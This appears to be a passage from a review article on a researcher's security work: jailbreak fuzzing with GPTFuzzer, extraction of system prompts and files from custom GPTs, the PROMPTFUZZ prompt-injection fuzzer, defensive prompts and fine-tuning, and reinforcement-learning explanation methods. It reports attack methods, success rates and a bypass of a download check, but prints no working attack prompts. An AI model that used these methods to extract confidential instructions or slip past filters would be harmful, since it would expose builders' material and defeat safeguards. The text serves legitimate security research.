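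Results for newer models are sparse. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that GPTFuzzer had a success rate of 34% on GPT-4o and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. It also reports 79% on Llama 3, where Chu and colleagues measured 31%. Different questions, budgets or judges could each cause this gap, so a single success rate on Llama 3 is hard to interpret without the details of the test.

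None of these studies reports a GPTFuzzer success rate for the strongest models of late 2026. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) provides the closest evidence, though it is indirect. It compared four families of attack, and fixed templates did worst, succeeding in under 3% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and under 0.5% on Claude Fable 5. An adaptive search succeeded in 5% to 9% of attempts. GPTFuzzer starts from fixed templates but then searches for better ones, so its rate on these models could be well above the fixed-template figures.

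### Publishing the tool, and possible remedies

A program that writes jailbreaks can help attackers as well as testers. Yu and colleagues accept that publishing it carries risks but argue for openness because developers can use the results to find and fix weaknesses. Before publishing, they informed the companies behind the commercial models they had attacked. They also decided to share the generated templates only with researchers with verified academic email addresses. In the 2023 paper, they add that the extra harm is minimal because public templates already worked well and other teams could have built something similar.

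The argument about minimal harm is convincing for ChatGPT, where a public template already got 99% of the questions answered. It is weaker for Llama 2, where fuzzing tripled the top-1 rate. The argument does not appear in *LLM-Fuzzer*, which used only questions that the public templates had failed on. Restricting access to the templates also offers limited protection, because the team publicly released the code and the judge model. By the team's own figures, anyone who runs them can produce a new working template for about five cents. Warning the companies early was probably the more useful precaution.

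Yu and colleagues doubt that blocklisting known templates or fine-tuning a model to refuse them would be enough. They argue that a blocklist is hard to keep complete and may block legitimate prompts, while fine-tuning is expensive and cannot cover undiscovered templates. They also note that a fuzzer sends so many queries that the provider may notice and cut off the attacker's access.

Later tests suggest that Yu and colleagues were too pessimistic about filters, at least against their own method. When Chu and colleagues put Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta, in front of the nine models, GPTFuzzer's average success rate fell from 58% to 1%. Unlike a list, a classifier can recognize new templates that resemble old ones, and GPTFuzzer's templates tend to resemble their seeds. PAIR and TAP, two attacks that do not start from human-written templates, still succeeded 56% and 59% of the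 time against the same filter. A filter that looks for unnatural text did nothing against GPTFuzzer, presumably because a language model writes its templates in fluent prose. These figures cover only attacks, so they do not measure how often the filters block legitimate prompts.

The evidence on fine-tuning is more mixed. Goel and colleagues trained Gemma 7B to respond safely to 1,171 prompts that had jailbroken it. When they attacked the model again with their improved fuzzer, the success rate dropped from 100% to 26%, and each success took about 11 times as many queries. However, the training prompts came from the same question sets as the test, so the protection may be weaker on unfamiliar questions. The fuzzer still found 26 templates that worked at least once on the retrained model, compared with 30 before.

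## Yu's other security research: prompt injection and explaining trained agents

Besides jailbreaks, Yu has studied prompt injection, which targets the instructions written by developers who build on a model. His first paper on the subject appeared in 2023, soon after OpenAI gave ordinary users a way to build on its models.

### Extracting the contents of custom GPTs

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up, without writing code, for a particular purpose such as suggesting recipes. The builder writes a system prompt and can also upload files for the model to consult and switch on a code interpreter, which lets the model run programs. OpenAI introduced custom GPTs in November 2023, and users had reportedly created three million by the following January, according to *When GPT Spills the Tea* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025). The system prompt and files are often all that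 distinguishes one custom GPT from another, so anyone who obtains both can make a close copy.

Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, tested 16 custom GPTs made by OpenAI and 200 made by others. They first queried an OpenAI interface that returned details missing from the public page, including the names and sizes of uploaded files. Then they asked each GPT for its system prompt and any uploaded files. They allowed up to three attempts per attack.

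| | Code interpreter off | Code interpreter on | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt extracted | 90 of 96 | 120 of 120 | 210 of 216 (97.2%) |
| Files extracted | 10 of 10 | 14 of 14 | 24 of 24 |

The attack prompts were simple, and some of the extracted system prompts contained instructions not to reveal them.

The team had no originals to compare the extracted text with, and a language model can invent a plausible system prompt or file. When Shen and colleagues later asked custom GPTs to list their files, the answers were 84% accurate with the code interpreter on and 65% accurate with it off. Invented file names are less of a worry in Yu's study because the team already had the real ones from the interface. For system prompts, a later experiment is somewhat reassuring. In *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025) attacked GPTs they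 had built with known instructions and found that the extracted text matched.

### Does it help to tell the model to keep a secret?

Builders were already sharing defensive prompts, which are lines in the system prompt that tell the model to refuse such requests. Yu and colleagues put a popular one into four GPTs of their own. Two had a system prompt to protect and two had a file, and one of each pair had the code interpreter on. Four of the paper's authors, all experienced in attacking language models, then had ten attempts each at every GPT. The table gives the number of attempts each one needed:

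| Attacker | System prompt, interpreter off | System prompt, interpreter on | File, interpreter off | File, interpreter on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | failed | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | failed | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | failed | 9 | 6 | 5 |

The paper's main text says that the experts bypassed the defense in all cases, but this is true only in that at least one expert broke each GPT. When the code interpreter was off, three of the four experts failed to extract the system prompt, and the fourth needed nine attempts. So the defense made a difference in that setting, at least against someone limited to ten attempts.

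The researchers recommend switching off the code interpreter if the GPT doesn't need it, to protect both system prompts and files. Their evidence is much better for system prompts than for files. All four attackers got the file whether the interpreter was on or off, taking an average of 3.25 attempts with it on and 4.75 with it off. The file's defensive prompt also covered only requests for the file, not requests for the model's instructions, and the model sometimes treated the file as part of its instructions. The researchers also recommend keeping confidential material out of custom GPTs altogether, which doesn't depend on these small numbers.

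### OpenAI's response and the larger studies

Yu and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI before publishing. By the time they finished the paper, direct queries to the interface no longer returned the file details. OpenAI also began warning builders who uploaded a file that users could download it if the code interpreter was on, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs might let users download your uploaded knowledge files* (2023). The company told WIRED that it was constantly working to make its models more robust against prompt injection while keeping them useful, in a statement reprinted in InfoQ's *Custom GPTs from OpenAI May Leak Sensitive Information* (2024).

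The fix to the interface was partial. In data from July 2024, Shen and colleagues found that OpenAI's servers still gave out the number and types of a GPT's files. When a conversation began, the servers also sent the file names and sizes to the user's browser, where anyone who inspected the traffic could read them.

Shen's team then tried to download the original files from 450 randomly chosen GPTs. OpenAI had by then added a check meant to let only the builder download them, but the team bypassed it. They succeeded with 284 of the 296 GPTs that had the code interpreter on, and with none of the 154 that had it off. They estimated that about 80,000 GPTs were exposed. These results support Yu's advice about the interpreter far more strongly than his own file experiment did, but only for the original files. A separate search tool sent the full text of 55% of the files to the user's browser,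 even when the interpreter was off.

System prompts also remained easy to extract. Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, report that 92.9% of custom GPTs leaked theirs (92.2% in the abstract). They describe a study of 14,904 GPTs, but their counts for this attack add up to 4,318 leaks among about 4,650. That is still a large sample, and the rate is close to the one Yu's team found. Wu and colleagues tested the top-ranked GPTs in OpenAI's store, whose builders might be expected to take more care, and 80.2% revealed their instructions after one basic request. The most effective of 12 more elaborate attacks then worked on 84% of the remaining GPTs.

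The newer studies disagree somewhat about defensive prompts. Shen and colleagues tested three of them, each with the same three ordinary system prompts. One defense failed with all three system prompts, another worked with only one, and the third blocked every download with two and most downloads with the other. Wu and colleagues had much better results when they rebuilt some of the GPTs they had attacked and added a longer defensive text, which cut the extraction of system prompts from 96.3% to zero.

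These results don't necessarily contradict Yu's. Wu's defensive text names several common kinds of attack, and the team tested it against a fixed set of attacks from the same literature. Yu's attackers could read each refusal and try something different. A defensive text may well stop every attack on a known list and still fail against a person who keeps trying new ones. None of these studies tested Wu's text against people like Yu's four experts.

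OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. Its *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* advises builders to move to plugins, which combine reusable instructions with connected apps. The retirement date is December 11, 2026, according to Koumpouras (2026) in *Το ChatGPT τελειώνει ένα από τα καλύτερα χαρακτηριστικά*, although OpenAI notes that timing can vary by plan. Affected business customers lost the ability to create custom GPTs in October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026).

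### PROMPTFUZZ

The custom GPT study relied on human-written attack prompts. *PROMPTFUZZ* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing, as GPTFuzzer had done for jailbreaks. Its test material came from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players protect an account with instructions to a language model and try to break into other players' accounts. A defense consists of one text before the attacker's input and another after it. An attacker can win by extraction, which means getting the model to reveal a secret access code, or by hijacking, which means making it output a set phrase that grants access.

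Both goals avoid GPTFuzzer's biggest measurement problem, which is that its judge model can misclassify a refusal. A short script can check whether a response contains the code or the phrase, so no judge model is needed.

PROMPTFUZZ divides its work into two stages. The preparation stage finds out which seeds and which mutation operators are worth using. For each goal, the team started with 80 human-written attack prompts and applied the same five kinds of rewriting as GPTFuzzer to each one. That makes 400 new prompts, which the program tries against 50 practice defenses, for a total of 20,000 queries. A seed's score is the share of these trials that its rewrites win:

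seed score = successes of its rewrites/(number of operators × number of defenses)

With five operators and 50 defenses, a seed whose rewrites succeed 50 times scores 50/250 = 0.2. The program keeps the 50 seeds with the highest scores. It scores each operator the same way, across all seeds, and saves each operator's 20 most successful rewrites.

The focus stage then attacks a different set of 150 defenses. It chooses seeds by tree search, much as GPTFuzzer does, but picks the more successful operators more often. It also gives the rewriting model three saved rewrites as examples of what has worked, chosen for their similarity to the current seed.

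The program drops weak prompts early. It tries each new prompt on one defense after another and stops when the prompt can no longer reach half the success rate of the best one so far. If the best prompt has beaten 60% of the 150 defenses, for instance, a new one must be able to beat 30%, or 45 defenses. By the paper's pseudocode, a prompt that never works would still use about 105 queries before being dropped, so the saving in queries is modest. The larger benefit is probably that dropped prompts cannot become seeds, whereas in GPTFuzzer a prompt needs only one success to become a seed.

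Yu and colleagues compared PROMPTFUZZ with a version of GPTFuzzer that they had adapted to prompt injection. Both had 150,000 queries per goal, which cost about $30, and both attacked a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5. The figures below are the share of defenses beaten by the best single prompt, then by at least one of the best five:

| Attack prompts | Extraction | Hijacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
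| Human-written seeds | 20.7% / 44.0% | 18.0% / 38.7% |
| Adapted GPTFuzzer | 35.3% / 62.0% | 52.7% / 77.3% |
| PROMPTFUZZ | 64.9% / 84.0% | 75.3% / 86.0% |

The results for both fuzzers are averages of five runs. The best-prompt rates varied by three or four points between runs, so gaps of 20 to 30 points are very unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less clear why PROMPTFUZZ did better. When the team removed early stopping, the best hijacking prompt's success rate fell from 75.3% to 40.7%, and removing seed ranking had almost the same effect. Either change left PROMPTFUZZ below the adapted GPTFuzzer, which reached 52.7% with neither feature. Something else in PROMPTFUZZ must therefore make hijacking harder unless both features compensate for it, and the paper doesn't explain what it is. For extraction, removing either feature lowered the success rate by only four to six points.

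The team also entered the Tensor Trust game itself, with the five best prompts for each goal and no hand-written additions. After two hours their account ranked seventh among more than 4,000. They had broken into the accounts ranked fifth, sixth, eighth and tenth, but not the top four. The result is a useful check because the fuzzer had not used these accounts to develop its prompts, although the rank also depends on how much the accounts they broke into held.

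With small changes, the prompts also worked on real applications. One extracted the system prompt from nine of ten popular custom GPTs and from four of ten popular applications on Coze, another platform for building chatbots. Some applications refused with "Sorry, bro! Not possible," the reply specified in the defensive prompt that Yu's team had tested in 2023.

### Training a model to resist

Since defensive text had not been enough, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,940 examples, following an OpenAI method that teaches a model to give the developer's instructions priority over conflicting ones. The best human-written prompt then beat fewer than 5% of the defenses. Because of the cost, the team ran PROMPTFUZZ against the new model only once. PROMPTFUZZ's best prompt still beat more than 10% of the defenses for each goal, and its prompts together beat more than 40%.

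The prompts that worked against the fine-tuned model were also harder to detect. The team submitted the 20 best prompts from each run to two commercial services that screen for prompt injection. Prompts developed against the ordinary model almost never got through. One service missed 90% of the extraction prompts and 70% of the hijacking prompts developed against the fine-tuned model, and the other missed 40% and 45%. The researchers suggest that a more resistant target forces the fuzzer toward stealthier prompts. If so, a developer can't assume that a filter will catch whatever gets past the model's training, because the same search can find prompts that evade both.

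*The Illusion of Role Separation*, a 2025 paper that Yu co-authored, examines what models learn from this sort of training. Zihao Wang, Yibo Jiang and their co-authors found that a fine-tuned model may recognize the developer's instructions by shortcuts, such as the type of task or how close the text is to the start of the input, without learning whose text it is. They propose changing the position numbers that the model receives with each piece of text so that the numbers mark the boundary between developer and user.

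### Finding the steps that decided an outcome

Yu's other main line of work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error. The agent observes the current state of its surroundings and takes an action, which leads to a new state. It chooses each action using a rule called a policy, which is usually a neural network. A number called the reward measures how well the agent is doing, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. One complete attempt at the task is called an episode.

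Suppose an agent defends a company's computer network. It takes 100 actions in an episode, the attack fails, and the agent receives a high reward. Someone deciding whether to trust the agent would want to know which actions stopped the attack. Many explanation methods only identify which features of a state led the agent to take a particular action. They don't show whether that action affected the result.

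AIRS, which Yu and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2023, was designed for security applications like this one. It models the relationship between the steps of an episode and the final reward, then picks out the steps that contribute most. An analyst can use these to look for the mistake behind a failure, or to notice that the agent is earning its reward in a way the designers did not intend. But like any model fitted to past episodes, AIRS can pick out a step that accompanies success without causing it.

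StateMask, from the same year, tests the steps by interfering with them. Zelei Cheng, Xian Wu and Yu were its joint first authors. They train a second neural network, the mask network, to watch the agent and output 0 or 1 in every state. At 0, the agent acts as usual. At 1, a random action replaces the agent's choice. The mask network's objective is to interfere without changing the result:

minimize |η(π) − η(π̄)|

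Here π is the agent's own policy, π̄ is the policy with some actions randomized, and η is the average total reward that a policy earns. In the network example, random actions during a quiet period might not reduce the reward, while a random action when the agent should disconnect an infected machine could lose the whole episode. The mask network learns not to randomize the action at that moment. The importance of a state is the probability that the mask network outputs 0 there.

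The mask network can trivially satisfy the objective by never interfering. The gap in reward is then zero, but every step looks equally important. Cheng, Wu, Yu and their colleagues address this in *RICE* (2024) by giving the network a small bonus each time it outputs 1. The size of the bonus roughly determines how much reward a step must be worth before the network stops interfering with it.

*RICE* also simplifies the training. StateMask needed a specially designed substitute for its objective and a method for optimizing under constraints. But if random actions never improve on a trained agent, closing the gap is the same as maximizing the masked agent's reward, an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem that the standard algorithm PPO can solve.

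These importance scores can mislead when an agent has two chances to do the same thing. If disconnecting the machine at either step 40 or step 45 would stop the attack, the mask network can randomize the action at one step without affecting the result, as long as it leaves the other unchanged. One step then gets a high score and the other a low one, even though either would have been enough.

### Using critical steps for training

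*RICE* is mainly meant to help agents that have stopped improving. An agent normally starts every episode from the same kind of situation, so it may get little practice at the moments that decide the outcome. RICE runs the agent through an episode, uses the mask network to find the most important state, and adds that state to the possible starting points. Training then continues from a mixture of ordinary starts and these critical states. The ordinary starts presumably keep the agent from forgetting how to reach the critical states.

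GPO, which Yu and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, applies the idea to language models that solve problems in several written steps. A chain of reasoning takes the place of an episode, and a correct answer earns the reward. GPO estimates how much each step changes the model's chance of success and identifies the step with the largest effect. It then has the model write new continuations from that point and concentrates training on them. Restarting partway through is easier here than in most reinforcement learning because it requires only the text written up to that step, rather than a simulator that can restore an earlier state.
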